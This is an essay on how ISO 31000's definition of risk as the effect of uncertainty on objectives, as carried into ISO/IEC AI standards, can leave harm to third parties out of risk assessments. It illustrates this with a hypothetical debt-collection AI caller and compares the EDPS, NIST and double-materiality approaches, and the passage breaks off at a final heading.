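# What objective-relative definitions of risk leave out for third parties and society

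## What management standards mean by risk

Risk management means working out what might go differently from what an organisation expects and deciding what to do about it. Companies, hospitals and government agencies often follow international standards for this, and since 2023 these have included standards for organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI). The AI standards are based on ISO 31000, a set of guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a worldwide federation of national standards bodies. ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are normally those of the organisation that manages the risk, but many of the people an AI system can harm do not belong to that organisation and had no part in choosing its objectives. How an assessor accounts for these people's losses therefore depends a good deal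 on how risk is defined and whose objectives the assessor considers.

### The definition and its notes

In the current edition, ISO's *Risk management* (2018), three notes follow the definition. The first explains an effect as "a deviation from the expected", which can be "positive, negative or both". A company that expects to sell 10,000 licences experiences an effect whether it sells 15,000 or 5,000. Risk therefore includes opportunities as well as threats, which is broader than its everyday meaning.

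According to the second note, objectives "can have different aspects and categories" and can apply at different levels. The 2009 edition gave financial, health and safety, and environmental goals as examples, and listed levels from the strategy of a whole organisation down to a single product or process. ISO cut the examples in 2018 but did not narrow the range of objectives. The definition does not limit objectives to profit, so a charity's aim of preventing malaria is as much an objective as a bank's return on capital. According to the third note, people usually describe a risk by its sources, the events that might occur, their consequences and their likelihood.

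In 2009, the standard included a note defining uncertainty as a complete or partial "deficiency of information" about an event, its consequence or its likelihood. On this reading, uncertainty depends on what somebody knows, so the definition of risk refers to a particular observer as well as to particular goals. The standard also defines "consequence" as the outcome of an event "affecting objectives", so the definitions of risk and consequence both refer to objectives.

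ISO defines a stakeholder as any person or organisation that can affect a decision or activity, may be affected by it, or believes it is affected. This includes shareholders and regulators, and also a passer-by whom a delivery robot might knock over. Stakeholders take part in the process mainly through consultation. In the 2009 edition, ISO wrote that consultation worked "through influence rather than power" and was "an input to decision making, not joint decision making". ISO dropped this passage in 2018, but it still describes consultation as a way of obtaining feedback to support decisions that the organisation makes.

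### How objectives came into the definition

In 2002 ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology, issued a generic vocabulary that defined risk as the combination of the probability of an event and its consequence. The British edition, BSI's *PD ISO/IEC Guide 73:2002* (2002), refers readers to a separate guide for safety matters, where the concern is preventing and mitigating harm.

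The reference to objectives came from Australia and New Zealand, whose joint standard AS/NZS 4360 dates from 1995. Chris Peace, a risk consultant in New Zealand, explained in 2009 that this standard already defined risk as "the chance of something happening that could have an impact on objectives". ISO used it as the basis for ISO 31000 but changed the definition of risk from the chance of an event to the effect on objectives. SafetyAtWorkBlog's *New ISO risk management standard* (2009) reported that Grant Purdy, an Australian specialist who worked on the new standard, described this as a shift of emphasis from "the event" to "the effect". A note to the 2009 definition kept the older formula as a common way of expressing risk. An assessor could therefore go on multiplying likelihoods by consequences much as before, although the test for what counts as a consequence had changed.

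The drafters defined risk in terms of objectives partly to give different fields a single language. Purdy (2010), in *ISO 31000:2009*, recounts that the process took four years and seven drafts, with input from hundreds of risk professionals, and was meant to begin clearing up the inconsistent definitions used in different fields. A definition in terms of objectives suits that purpose because it doesn't specify the subject matter, so an insurer, a mine and a port can each supply their own. The terms of reference that Kevin Knight, chair of the ISO working group, presented in *Transitioning to the New Risk Management Standard* (2009) accordingly covered every type of organisation and risk. They also included helping organisations to "maximize opportunities and minimize losses", an aim that would have fitted awkwardly with a definition restricted to harm.

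The drafters also wanted people to consider risk in ordinary decisions. Under the 2009 principles, risk management is part of decision making, and Knight described the ideal organisation as one that explicitly considers risk in every decision, large or small. Purdy also complained that, under the traditional approach, overstated likelihoods sometimes produced "phantom risks". Kevin Jones, who writes SafetyAtWorkBlog, thought this especially relevant to workplace safety, but he also expected the new definition to cause problems for safety, environmental and quality standards, which overlapped with the earlier approach. Purdy acknowledged the difficulty for specialists with their own vocabulary and thought standardisation required compromise.

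ISO is revising the standard again. The project began on 11 October 2024, according to the entry *Risk management* from DIN, the German standards body. ISO sent out a committee draft of its *Risk management* for study and ballot on 7 January 2026 and closed the comment period on 1 March. In June 2026 ISO still listed the project at that stage, with the enquiry and approval stages to come. Committee drafts circulate only among ISO's members, so it is unclear whether the definition will change. The 2018 wording stands for now. ISO also lists an ad hoc group on "Societal risk management" under the same technical committee, and a formal liaison to the committee that writes AI standards. Ad hoc groups in ISO study a question and report back, so this one suggests that ISO is interested in risk at the level of society, but not that it has a new definition yet.

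### The process, and where objectives enter

The process in ISO (2018) is a cycle, with consultation and review alongside every step. Suppose a bank wants an AI model to decide on loan applications. The bank first sets the scope of the exercise, which includes choosing the relevant objectives. It might choose lower losses from default and compliance with lending law.

Next it establishes the context, the environment in which it "seeks to define and achieve its objectives". Loan applicants first appear at this step, because the external context includes the needs, values and expectations of outside stakeholders. Peace saw this step as an advantage over simpler methods. He cited research on a five-step guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator. The research found that some employers had left whole groups of employees out of their assessments. He attributed these omissions to the lack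 of any statement of context. On this argument, a framework that starts from the organisation can include people whom a list of hazards alone would miss.

Before it assesses any risks, the bank also sets its risk criteria, the terms of reference for judging whether a risk is acceptable. ISO asks an organisation to specify the amount and type of risk it may take, "relative to objectives". The criteria should reflect the organisation's values and resources and take account of its obligations and stakeholders' views. IADC's *Risk Criteria*, a drilling-industry lexicon entry that reproduces ISO's vocabulary, notes that criteria can also come from laws, standards and policies. The bank might set a maximum default rate and take from anti-discrimination law a limit on how far approval rates may differ between groups. Boards are sometimes reluctant to write such figures down. CAUL OER Collective's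 *Risk assessment process*, an open university textbook, attributes this to fear that a critic could later point out that the directors had been willing to accept a certain level of harm to people.

The next step, risk identification, is meant to find and describe risks that "might help or prevent an organization achieving its objectives", whether or not the organisation controls their sources. The bank might list a recession that makes the model's predictions unreliable, or a court ruling against automated refusals. The objectives largely determine what goes on the list at this step.

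Risk analysis then estimates the likelihood of each event, the size of its consequences and the effectiveness of existing controls. A "consequence" here is an outcome that affects the organization's objectives. If the model turns away creditworthy applicants, the bank will record lost interest. It will also record a failure to provide fair access to credit if it has adopted that as an objective, although the model and the applicants are the same in both cases. ISO cautions that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, which can be a problem when the consequences are severe, and recommends combining several techniques.

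In risk evaluation, the bank compares these results with its criteria. It may then decide to do nothing further, look for ways to reduce the risk, or reconsider its objectives. ISO adds that decisions should take account of "the actual and perceived consequences to external and internal stakeholders". Knight also listed the "tolerability of risks to others" among the matters to consider in evaluation. Of all the steps in the process, this one probably gives the most room to outsiders' interests. But it comes only after the bank has listed its risks, and ISO sets no threshold for considering those interests.

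The last main step is risk treatment. The bank can abandon the project, change the likelihood or the consequences, share the risk through contracts or insurance, or make an informed decision to keep it. It can also take on more risk to pursue an opportunity. It chooses among these options by weighing the benefits for "the achievement of the objectives" against cost, effort and other disadvantages. ISO says the justification should go beyond money and cover all of the organisation's obligations, its voluntary commitments and the views of stakeholders. The risk that remains after treatment is the residual risk, which, as Knight noted, can include risks that nobody has identified. The bank decides whether the residual risk is acceptable and, if it is not, continues treatment.

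### How the definition reaches AI

Two standards from 2023 apply this scheme to AI. The first, ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology* (2023), gives guidance on risk management to organisations that develop, provide or use AI systems. It follows the clauses of ISO 31000, adopts its definitions and adds advice specific to AI. Under its explicit division of labour, an organisation's governing body sets the objectives and the overall risk appetite, meaning the amount and type of risk the organisation is willing to take, and management identifies, assesses and treats particular risks.

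Much of the added advice concerns effects outside the organisation. Because AI can have far-reaching effects on stakeholders, organisations should seek dialogue with diverse internal and external groups. They should also monitor how their systems interact with existing social patterns in ways that affect privacy, employment or human rights. Yet the underlying definition of risk is still the one from ISO 31000. In a note, ISO/IEC warn that some other standards, for example in safety, use "risk" for negative outcomes only, and that the difference "can often cause confusion".

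The second standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies and processes through which an organisation governs its AI work. It carries more weight than ISO 31000 in that organisations can be certified against it, whereas ISO 31000 is guidance and was not intended for certification. National bodies have also begun to adopt the text. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information technology* (2024) is an identical Indian edition.

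ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the original of that text, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", leaving out the words "on objectives" found in ISO 31000. Taken literally, this would include a deviation from anybody's expectations. But the omission probably has little to do with AI, since the standard shares its core definitions with ISO's other management system standards. Objectives also appear elsewhere in the text. It defines an objective as a "result to be achieved", and the organisation sets its own AI objectives. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, explains that when the organisation assesses risks, it has to compare them with its risk criteria and those AI objectives.

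The risk assessment clause does go beyond ISO 31000 in another way, by requiring organisations to consider "potential consequences to the organization, individuals, and societies" (quoted in Thakkar, 2024, *How to carry out ISO 42001 AI risk assessments*). The assessment therefore explicitly includes people outside the organisation, although, as Thakkar observes, the clause gives no detailed guidance on how to carry it out. A separate clause requires an impact assessment, a structured study of what a system may do to individuals, groups and society.

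### Another definition, and the parties involved

Safety standards that follow ISO/IEC Guide 51, and the European Union's AI Act, instead define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. This definition does not mention anyone's objectives, and it does not count unexpected benefits as risks.

Whichever definition of risk applies, it helps to distinguish an AI system's provider, its deployer and third parties. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it under its own authority in the course of its work. If a software company builds the loan model and sells it to the bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A third party is anyone else the system affects who has no contract with either, such as a rejected applicant who was never the bank's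 customer. (In procurement, "third party" often means an outside supplier instead.) In ISO's vocabulary, all of them are stakeholders. But the company and the bank can each run a risk management process with their own objectives and criteria, while the applicant has no such process and is considered only in theirs.

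## The argument that harm to others can count as no risk

Under ISO's definition, harm to an outsider adds to an organisation's risk only if it affects some objective. An organisation could therefore apply the definition correctly and find no risk in an action that injures someone. A little mathematics shows when this happens and which words in the definition cause it.

### The argument in exact terms

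Suppose an organisation has *n* objectives, and for each of them some measure of success, such as annual profit or the number of customers lost. Let ω stand for a complete description of how things turn out, including what happens to people the organisation has never heard of. Let *f*ᵢ(ω) be the result on objective *i*, and let *r*ᵢ be a reference value, the result that the organisation expects. The deviation on that objective is

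*D*ᵢ(ω) = *f*ᵢ(ω) − *r*ᵢ.

Nobody knows in advance which ω will occur, so each action has a probability distribution over the possibilities. The risk of an action is the joint probability distribution of the deviations (*D*₁, …, *D*ₙ). It has to be a joint distribution because bad results can occur together, and a firm that could survive either a lawsuit or a year of heavy losses might not survive both at once.

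This stays fairly close to ISO's wording. The deviations are the "effect", the probabilities express the "uncertainty", and the functions *f*ᵢ represent the "objectives". If two actions give the same joint distribution over *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, and the organisation uses the same reference values for both, they carry the same risk. The harm that somebody else suffers, *h*(ω), enters the calculation only if it is one of the objectives or affects one. Otherwise the two actions can differ in *h* by any amount and still carry the same risk.

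The same goes for any figure that an assessor calculates from the distribution, such as the expected loss or the probability of missing a target. Stricter risk criteria don't help either, because two identical risks will both pass or both fail. ISO's request to consider consequences for stakeholders helps only if readers take "consequences" in its everyday sense, which the drafters probably intended, rather than in its technical sense of outcomes that affect objectives.

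### Two versions of a debt-collection caller

A hypothetical firm collects debts with an AI system that phones people and asks them to pay. The firm can choose between two versions, each of which makes 100,000 calls a year. Version A calls only people who owe money. Version B calls 1,000 people a year who owe nothing. Some of them lose sleep or spend evenings looking for old bank statements, but none of them pay or complain. Version A makes those 1,000 calls to debtors who can't pay, so the calls bring in nothing either.

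The firm's objectives concern profit, complaints and legal costs. It thinks there is a one in five chance of a bad year, perhaps because of a recession.

| | Ordinary year (80%) | Bad year (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit, either version | £2,000,000 | £1,500,000 |
| Complaints, either version | 300 | 500 |
| Legal costs, either version | £100,000 | £250,000 |
| People wrongly pursued, version A | 0 | 0 |
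| People wrongly pursued, version B | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose the firm takes the figures for an ordinary year as its reference values. Both versions then have an 80% chance of no deviation and a 20% chance of a year in which profit is £500,000 lower, complaints are 200 higher and legal costs are £150,000 higher. The risks are identical because the calculation does not use the last two rows of the table.

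The conclusion is only that a competent assessment of the firm's risks under this definition would give the manager no reason to prefer version A. It doesn't follow that the firm may use version B, since the law might forbid it and a decent manager would prefer version A anyway.

The example also assumes that the victims don't complain. If 50 of them complained each year, the two versions would differ in their complaints figures, although the difference would be 50 complaints rather than 1,000 people. The firm could also adopt a further objective of not pursuing people who owe nothing, and the versions would then differ in risk too. Even then, the assessment can leave out some kinds of harm.

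### Harm that is certain

Suppose the firm does adopt that objective and measures it by the number of people wrongly pursued. A trial shows that version B makes this mistake in one call out of 100. If the mistakes are independent of one another, the yearly number will average 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 31, so it will fall between 940 and 1,060 in roughly 95 years out of 100. If the firm takes 1,000 as the expected number, its risk consists of the deviations from that number, and the 1,000 people themselves don't count as risk because they are part of the forecast.

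The problem grows with scale. If version B made 10 million calls, it would wrongly pursue about 100,000 people, and the number would usually stay within about 620 of that figure. As an operation expands, the deviation shrinks relative to the total harm, so the total becomes more predictable. The call may still come as a complete surprise to any one person, but the firm has good information and bases its assessment on its own forecast.

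ISO's account of uncertainty as a deficiency of information also supports this argument, because a firm with years of call records lacks very little information about its error rate. ISO does state that a consequence "can be certain or uncertain", but the consequence must still be the outcome of an event, and the risk must still be an effect of uncertainty. A flood that may or may not happen, but would certainly destroy the servers in the basement, would meet both conditions.

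Research on hiring software shows that less uncertainty can mean more harm. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, use a common test of disparate impact, under which a selection process is unfair if any group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. They compare tools with the same average ratio but different amounts of variation. When the average is 0.85, more variation makes an unfair outcome more likely, by over 60% in their illustration. When the average is 0.75, more variation makes an unfair outcome less likely, because the ratio sometimes rises above 0.8 by chance. Among tools that average 0.75, the one with the least uncertainty therefore discriminates most consistently. An employer who expected a ratio of 0.75 and got it would record no deviation, even though the result fails the test.

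An assessor still needs to know how far the actual outcome may differ from the expected one, as well as how bad the expected one is. Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies of fairness in hiring tools and found that they often left out this uncertainty. Only one of the 21 metrics they examined could quantify probabilistic uncertainty, and 75% of the time the results came without any estimate of variability.

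Terje Aven, a risk scientist at the University of Stavanger, has used road deaths to criticise definitions that equate risk with uncertainty alone. The number of deaths in a country changes little from year to year, so forecasters can predict it quite closely. The risk would be small under such a definition, even though thousands of people will die. ISO's definition differs because it also refers to effects, but the example counts against it too if the effect is a deviation from the forecast.

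### Harm done when the objective is achieved

Some systems harm people by working as intended. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, describe an invented but realistic exam monitor called Proctify. It analyses a student's face, head position and gaze on video during an online exam, and raises an alarm if the student looks away from the screen or leaves the room. An instructor then decides what to do.

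Suppose a university's objective is to catch everyone who cheats, and its exam-monitoring software catches all of them with no false alarms. Every honest student has still had to take the exam, often at home, while the software examined their face. This is not a deviation from the university's objective, because watching students is how the university achieves it.

The conflict is starker when a police force wants to identify everyone at a demonstration. As its face recognition improves, the shortfall from its objective shrinks and fewer people can protest anonymously. An engineer who halved the error rate would reduce the force's risk while increasing the loss to the protesters.

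Organisations can usually see harm from a malfunction more easily than harm from surveillance that works, which does not show up in their own results. Golpayegani and colleagues also model the facial recognition check that Uber uses to verify its drivers, which has disadvantaged some demographic groups. When the check rejects a genuine driver, Uber loses that driver's work, so at least part of the harm shows up in the company's results.

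The university could adopt students' privacy as a second objective, and every exam would then count against that objective. But its two objectives would conflict. ISO recommends that an organisation's commitment to risk management include how it deals with conflicting objectives. It doesn't propose a method, so the university could follow the recommendation by always putting detecting cheating first.

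### Gains set against losses

Because effects can be positive as well as negative, an assessor can set one person's gain against another's loss. Suppose the debt-collection firm adopts accurate billing as an objective and measures it by the average error in the amounts it demands. Version B demands £200 from each of the 1,000 people who owe nothing, and asks 2,000 real debtors for £100 less than they each owe. The overcharges and undercharges each total £200,000, so the average error is zero and the firm fully meets its objective by this measure.

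The definition would also allow the firm to record excessive and insufficient demands as separate objectives, and the joint distribution would then keep them distinct. The problem is therefore partly the firm's poor measure of accuracy, but the definition makes such a measure easier to adopt because it treats gains and losses as the same sort of thing with opposite signs.

The risk scholar John Adams objects to this feature in an essay titled *ISO 31000*. He points out that ordinary dictionaries define risk as the possibility of something bad, and that most specialists use the word the same way, from Britain's workplace safety regulator to the analysts who calculate how much a bank could lose. His complaint is mainly about communication, because risk managers have to talk to people who don't share ISO's vocabulary. But it also matters to outsiders, because someone who hears that a project's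 overall risk is low will probably assume that little harm is likely, when the figure could also reflect large harms and large benefits.

Hillson (2009), in *The Definition Debate*, took the opposite view, reporting that most risk specialists had come to accept that risk includes both upside and downside. A firm that looks only for threats may miss opportunities, including opportunities to benefit other people. But a definition can refer to objectives without counting gains. Adams quotes one from COSO, which publishes a widely used framework for corporate risk, that covered only events that "adversely affect the achievement of objectives". Under that wording, an assessor could not record a gain as a risk with the opposite sign. The two versions of the caller would still carry the same risk, because neither damages the firm's objectives more than the other. Whether one person's benefit can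 ever justify another's loss is a separate moral question.

### The risk scientists' objection

Aven has also raised a more basic objection to the ISO definition, asking whether there is no risk if nobody has defined any objectives. A defender could reply that people always have some objectives, even if they haven't written them down. That is plausible for a company, but less so for the people whom version B pursues. They have an interest in not being called by a firm they have never heard of, but they haven't set out to achieve this, so it is a stretch to call it an objective.

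In *On the new ISO guide on risk management terminology*, Aven (2011) reviews the vocabulary behind ISO 31000 and concludes that it fails to define many key concepts consistently and meaningfully, with risk as his main example. In *On how to understand and express enterprise risk*, Aven and Aven (2011) worry that defining risk in terms of objectives leads organisations to concentrate on "meeting some more or less arbitrary objectives" rather than looking for the best overall solution. They would instead describe consequences on scales of impact or severity, and they illustrate this with a large oil company.

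However, they judge which solution is best from "a value creation point of view", and their subject is risk to an enterprise. A company could create a good deal of value by that standard while harming people outside it. Their argument shows that objectives are an unreliable guide even to an organisation's own interests, but it doesn't by itself require a risk assessment to consider outsiders.

The Society for Risk Analysis (2018) gives a broader definition in a glossary by a committee that Aven led. The committee thought that agreement on a single definition was unrealistic, so it listed seven. One defines risk as uncertainty about and severity of an activity's consequences "with respect to something that humans value". The committee's general account of risk uses the same phrase and adds that at least one possible outcome must be undesirable. Wilson and colleagues adopt this definition for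 AI hiring tools, where job seekers as well as employers have something at stake.

Applied to the debt-collection caller, the Society's wording distinguishes the two versions, because people value not being chased for money they don't owe, whether or not the firm has an objective about it. An assessor could still leave these people out, because the glossary describes consequences as effects on "the values defined", and someone has to define them. But critics could then point to the omission of the 1,000 people as an error, since the assessment would be an incomplete account of the caller's risks. Under an objective-relative definition, the same assessment could be complete and correct.

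The Society also concedes in its glossary that the ISO definition can be interpreted in several ways, one of which makes it a special case of the Society's own definitions, with consequences "seen in relation to the objectives". One of the Society's seven definitions is very close to ISO's, since it describes risk as deviation from a reference value together with the associated uncertainties. The concession is reasonable because an organisation's objectives are among the things that humans value. An assessment based on them therefore covers part of what the Society means by risk, but it is a mistake to treat that part as the whole.

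Another way to repair the ISO scheme is to add a term to it. In their machine-readable vocabulary for describing AI risks, Golpayegani and colleagues keep "consequence" for outcomes that affect objectives and add "impact" for effects on individuals, groups, society and the environment. They did this to answer Soler and colleagues, who had found that ISO's focus on the organisation missed the EU AI Act's concern with people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Golpayegani and colleagues also redefine risk in terms of potential harm.

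This vocabulary can describe the harm to the wrongly pursued people, though perhaps not reliably. In their scheme, an impact is the outcome of a consequence, and a consequence affects objectives. On a strict reading, harm that affects no objective doesn't follow from a consequence, so it doesn't count as an impact. Someone describing version B would probably, and sensibly, record the wrongful calls as a consequence anyway. It would be simpler to let an impact follow directly from an event.

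Aven later extended his criticism to the influence of standards in general. Aven and Ylönen (2019), in *The strong power of standards in the safety and risk fields*, use ISO 31000 as their main case and call the growing reliance on such standards a serious threat to the field's progress. They want guidance to come from broader and more scientific forums. The oil company example suggests that a scientific forum wouldn't necessarily do more for outsiders, but it would make it easier to argue about whose values an assessment should cover.

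### Whether "expected" means predicted or planned

How far the argument holds depends on what ISO means by "the expected", which it doesn't explain. The term could mean what the organisation predicts or what it plans. The Open Risk Manual, an online reference work, includes both, referring to outcomes that an entity "planned or expected". *Error management for musicians*, a paper that borrows ideas from aviation and other high-risk fields, explains the ISO definition in terms of the chance that things will not go according to plan.

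The choice of baseline changes the numbers for the debt-collection caller. Profit in a bad year is £500,000 short of a plan based on an ordinary year, but £400,000 short of the average forecast of £1,900,000. An ordinary year is £100,000 above that forecast. The figures change in the same way for both versions, so the two still carry equal risk, and the central argument does not depend on which baseline is used.

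The choice of reading matters more when harm is certain. On the planned reading, if the firm plans to pursue nobody wrongly, 1,000 wrongful calls are a deviation of 1,000, however accurately the firm predicted them. This is an advantage of the planned reading, which also fits better with the idea of an objective as something to aim at. But if the firm is sure of the number, the deviation is hardly an effect of *uncertainty*. And if the plan tolerates one wrongful call in 100, version B matches the plan exactly.

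Hillson's objection to the ISO definition would make the first difficulty worse. He argues that a risk is an uncertainty that would affect objectives if it occurred, and that ISO confuses this with the effect itself. His version encourages managers to prevent accidents rather than clean up after them, but he insists that a risk "may never happen", which rules out harm that is sure to happen. He agrees with ISO that risk should be judged against objectives. Most of the earlier standards he lists also used objectives, at least for a project or a business, so the problem for outsiders is older than ISO 31000.

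### Whose objectives count

The definition refers only to "objectives" and does not specify whose, but the text around it has mostly referred to the organisation's own. A committee draft of the vocabulary from ISO (2007) began with organisations and the risks that may affect the achievement of "their objectives". The introduction to the 2009 edition of ISO 31000 described risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. ISO removed that sentence in 2018, but the current principles are still meant to help an organisation manage the effects of uncertainty on "its objectives".

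The Open Risk Manual gives a more generous reading of the definition, in which objectives belong to a particular person or legal entity and risk always exists from somebody's point of view. A defender of the definition can then say that versions A and B carry the same risk *for the firm*, but version B carries more risk for a person who might receive one of its calls. On this view, the definition still counts harm to other people as a risk for them, and the argument shows only what everyone should have expected, that one party's risk assessment does not cover everybody else's risks.

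I find no flaw in that reply as a matter of logic.

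## Adding other people's interests to the objectives

A defender of the management definition can go further and argue that an organisation doesn't have to treat harm to outsiders as somebody else's risk, because it can make their safety one of its own objectives. The possibility of injuring them then counts as a risk, and the organisation has to deal with it as it would a possible fall in sales.

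The defence relies on the fact that the definition doesn't restrict what objectives can be about, so it can cover any interest that an organisation adopts or a law imposes. If ISO had listed the interests that count, it would have to revise the list whenever a new kind of harm was discovered, whereas an organisation can add an objective at its next meeting. The harm is then handled by a process that already has a budget and somebody in charge. Managers probably read the risk register, the list of risks that the organisation tracks, but may forget a separate statement of ethics.

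Defenders can also point out that somebody has to choose what matters under every definition, including the Society for Risk Analysis's. If the debt-collection firm ignores the 1,000 people whom version B wrongly pursues, it has chosen poor objectives, and a new definition of risk wouldn't make its managers care about those people.

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, lets an organisation choose its definition of risk. According to a note in the text, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces in full, the organisation should first "adopt a vision of risk adapted to its context". This can include the harm-centred definition from Guide 51, so a company that makes AI for hospitals could use that definition and keep the rest of the management system.

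### A separate assessment of impacts

An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 suggests eleven objectives for organisations, including safety, privacy, fairness and environmental impact. An organisation that chooses fairness, for example, should build it into the system's requirements, data selection, model training and pre-release tests. But the list is optional, and each organisation decides which objectives are relevant.

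Organisations that want to conform to the standard must carry out the impact assessment, whatever their objectives. It has to cover the potential consequences of a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse for individuals, groups and societies. The accompanying guidance recommends considering effects on people's legal position, life opportunities, physical and psychological well-being, and human rights. An assessor of version B of the debt-collection caller would therefore have good reason to record the 1,000 people's lost sleep, even if none of them complained.

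The organisation must then "consider the results" in its risk assessment, but that assessment starts from the organisation's own objectives. Under the risk assessment clause, the organisation identifies risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives", then assesses what those risks could mean for itself, for individuals and for societies. On a strict reading, harm to an individual counts only as a consequence of a risk that already affects the objectives. If the firm's objectives concern only profit, complaints and legal costs, its assessor could consider the impact findings, conclude that the wrongful calls affect none of these, and leave the calls out of the risk assessment. An auditor might well object, but the wording doesn't clearly rule this out. Still, the firm would have a document describing the harm, which an assessment of its own risks alone would not have produced.

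In May 2025, ISO/IEC published more detailed guidance on how to carry out and document these assessments, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005). According to its introduction, the governing body can use the findings to check whether a system fits the company's "values and goals", and risk managers can include foreseeable impacts on other people in the overall risk assessment.

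The annexes to ISO/IEC 42005, which the law firm CMS summarises in *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, connect impact assessment with risk management. Annex A matches the guidance to the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001. Annex B distinguishes an impact assessment from general risk management and explains how the findings of one feed into the other. Another annex provides a template for sorting harms and benefits under headings such as fairness, privacy and reliability. The standard also gives advice on coordinating the work with privacy, human rights and environmental assessments, so that a company doesn't have to repeat the same questions.

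The organisation's own aims nevertheless affect how it assesses impacts. ISO/IEC's final draft, from January 2025, lists objectives and risk appetite among the internal factors that can shape the process, and competition among the external ones. An organisation may also assess only "high-risk" systems, if it documents what it means by the term. The debt-collection firm might reasonably consider its caller a routine office tool, in which case it would never fully assess the effects on the 1,000 people. The draft also mentions a brief screening exercise, but this would help only if the person doing it thought to ask about wrong numbers.

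The two standards define impact assessment slightly differently, and the difference may be important. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as a process by which an organisation identifies, evaluates and addresses impacts, while the final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 defines it as a process by which the organisation considers them.

### An objective taken from the law

ISO's scheme can be used with an objective that protects other people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, did this in its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (November 2025), written for institutions that develop, buy or use AI systems. The guidance takes its vocabulary and process from ISO 31000, but the EDPS assumes that the institution's objective is to process personal data without impeding the fundamental rights of the people concerned.

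That assumption changes everything else in the scheme. The source of risk is the processing of personal data, the event is a situation in which the processing interferes with someone's rights, and the consequence is the harm to that person. In practice, the EDPS treats a breach of data protection law as the event, because compliance is a proxy for protecting rights. An institution then grades each risk by its likelihood and the severity of its impact on people. In the matrix that the EDPS reproduces, a risk with very significant severity is rated "very high" even if it is unlikely.

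This approach also handles certain harm better. Because the baseline is the law, an institution that expects its system to misidentify 1,000 people can't set that harm aside as part of the forecast. A breach that is almost certain gets a higher grade because of its likelihood. The formal argument from the previous section is therefore much weaker here, and the EDPS achieves this while keeping ISO's terms.

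However, the scheme covers only people whose data an institution processes, and the guidance concentrates on a few principles that technical measures can help with, such as fairness, accuracy and security. A system could harm people in other ways, for example by making their jobs unnecessary. The EDPS also leaves each institution to analyse its risks and compare them with its own criteria. The assumption about objectives is plausible because the institutions are public bodies with a legal duty to protect these rights. A private company has similar duties under data protection law, but it also has commercial objectives.

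### Counting harm without setting a tolerance

In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes risk as a combined measure of an event's probability and the size of its consequences (*Framing Risk*, 2023). NIST adapted this description from ISO 31000 but left out the reference to objectives. Harm counts whether it falls on individuals, communities, organisations, society, the environment or the planet, and NIST warns that the people harmed are "not always direct users of a system". Version B therefore carries more risk than version A under this framework, even if the firm has no objective concerning the people it calls.

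An organisation's objectives still affect how much risk it decides to accept. NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk "in order to achieve its objectives". It does not prescribe a level, and says that organisations should define a reasonable tolerance themselves where no law or established guideline applies. The firm would have to count the 1,000 people, but it could still decide that this number was tolerable.

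Tolerance can even affect whom the organisation listens to. In a table that matches its framework with ISO/IEC 42001, NIST includes consultation with affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". A firm with a high tolerance for wrongful calls could conclude that it didn't need to ask anyone about them. But NIST also calls for a process for affected communities to report problems and appeal against outcomes, which would help the people on the firm's list if they found out about it.

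NIST is revising the framework, so these provisions may change.

### Keeping two accounts

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, distinguish more directly between a company's risks and other people's. Under Principle 17, companies should carry out human rights due diligence, which means assessing their actual and potential effects on people's rights, acting on the findings, tracking the results and reporting what they have done. According to the official commentary, a company can do this within its ordinary risk management system, but only if that system covers risks to the people whose rights are at stake as well as material risks to the company.

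This condition allows the company to keep its existing process without letting its own interests decide what goes into it. Under the Principles, good works elsewhere also can't offset a failure to respect human rights, so the debt-collection firm couldn't set a discount for some debtors against wrongful demands sent to other people. The Principles are not legally binding in themselves, but some countries have written parts of them into law.

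EU sustainability reporting is a more detailed precedent. Under the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022, large companies have to apply "double materiality". They must report a matter if it could significantly affect the company's finances, or if the company significantly affects people or the environment through it. They judge the severity of a negative impact by its scale, how widespread it is and how hard it would be to put right. If the impact hasn't happened yet, they also consider its likelihood, but for human rights impacts, severity takes precedence.

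Suppose the debt-collection firm used this method, although it would be much too small for the EU rules to apply. Fifty of the people it wrongly pursues complain, and each receives £200. In the same year, its phone charges rise and it expects to lose some debtors' records in a data leak.

| Matter | Effect on the firm | Effect on other people | Why the firm reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful calls | £10,000 in compensation | 1,000 people pursued for money they don't owe | Impact |
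| Higher phone charges | £150,000 in costs | None | Finances |
| Data leak | £400,000 in fines and legal fees | 30,000 people's debts exposed | Both |

If the firm ranked these matters by their cost to itself, the wrongful calls would come last and might be left out of the report. Keeping two accounts separates the £10,000 from the 1,000 people, so a low figure in one doesn't offset a high figure in the other. The firm also doesn't have to claim that it cares about phone charges and strangers' lost sleep for the same reason.

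An AI developer could keep its records in the same way. The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 is already close to a second account, but its findings then go into a risk assessment that refers to the organisation's objectives. Double materiality would keep the impact visible even if the risk assessor had no use for it. However, it only requires disclosure, so a company can report a severe impact accurately and continue to cause it.

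### Whether a finding can stop a deployment

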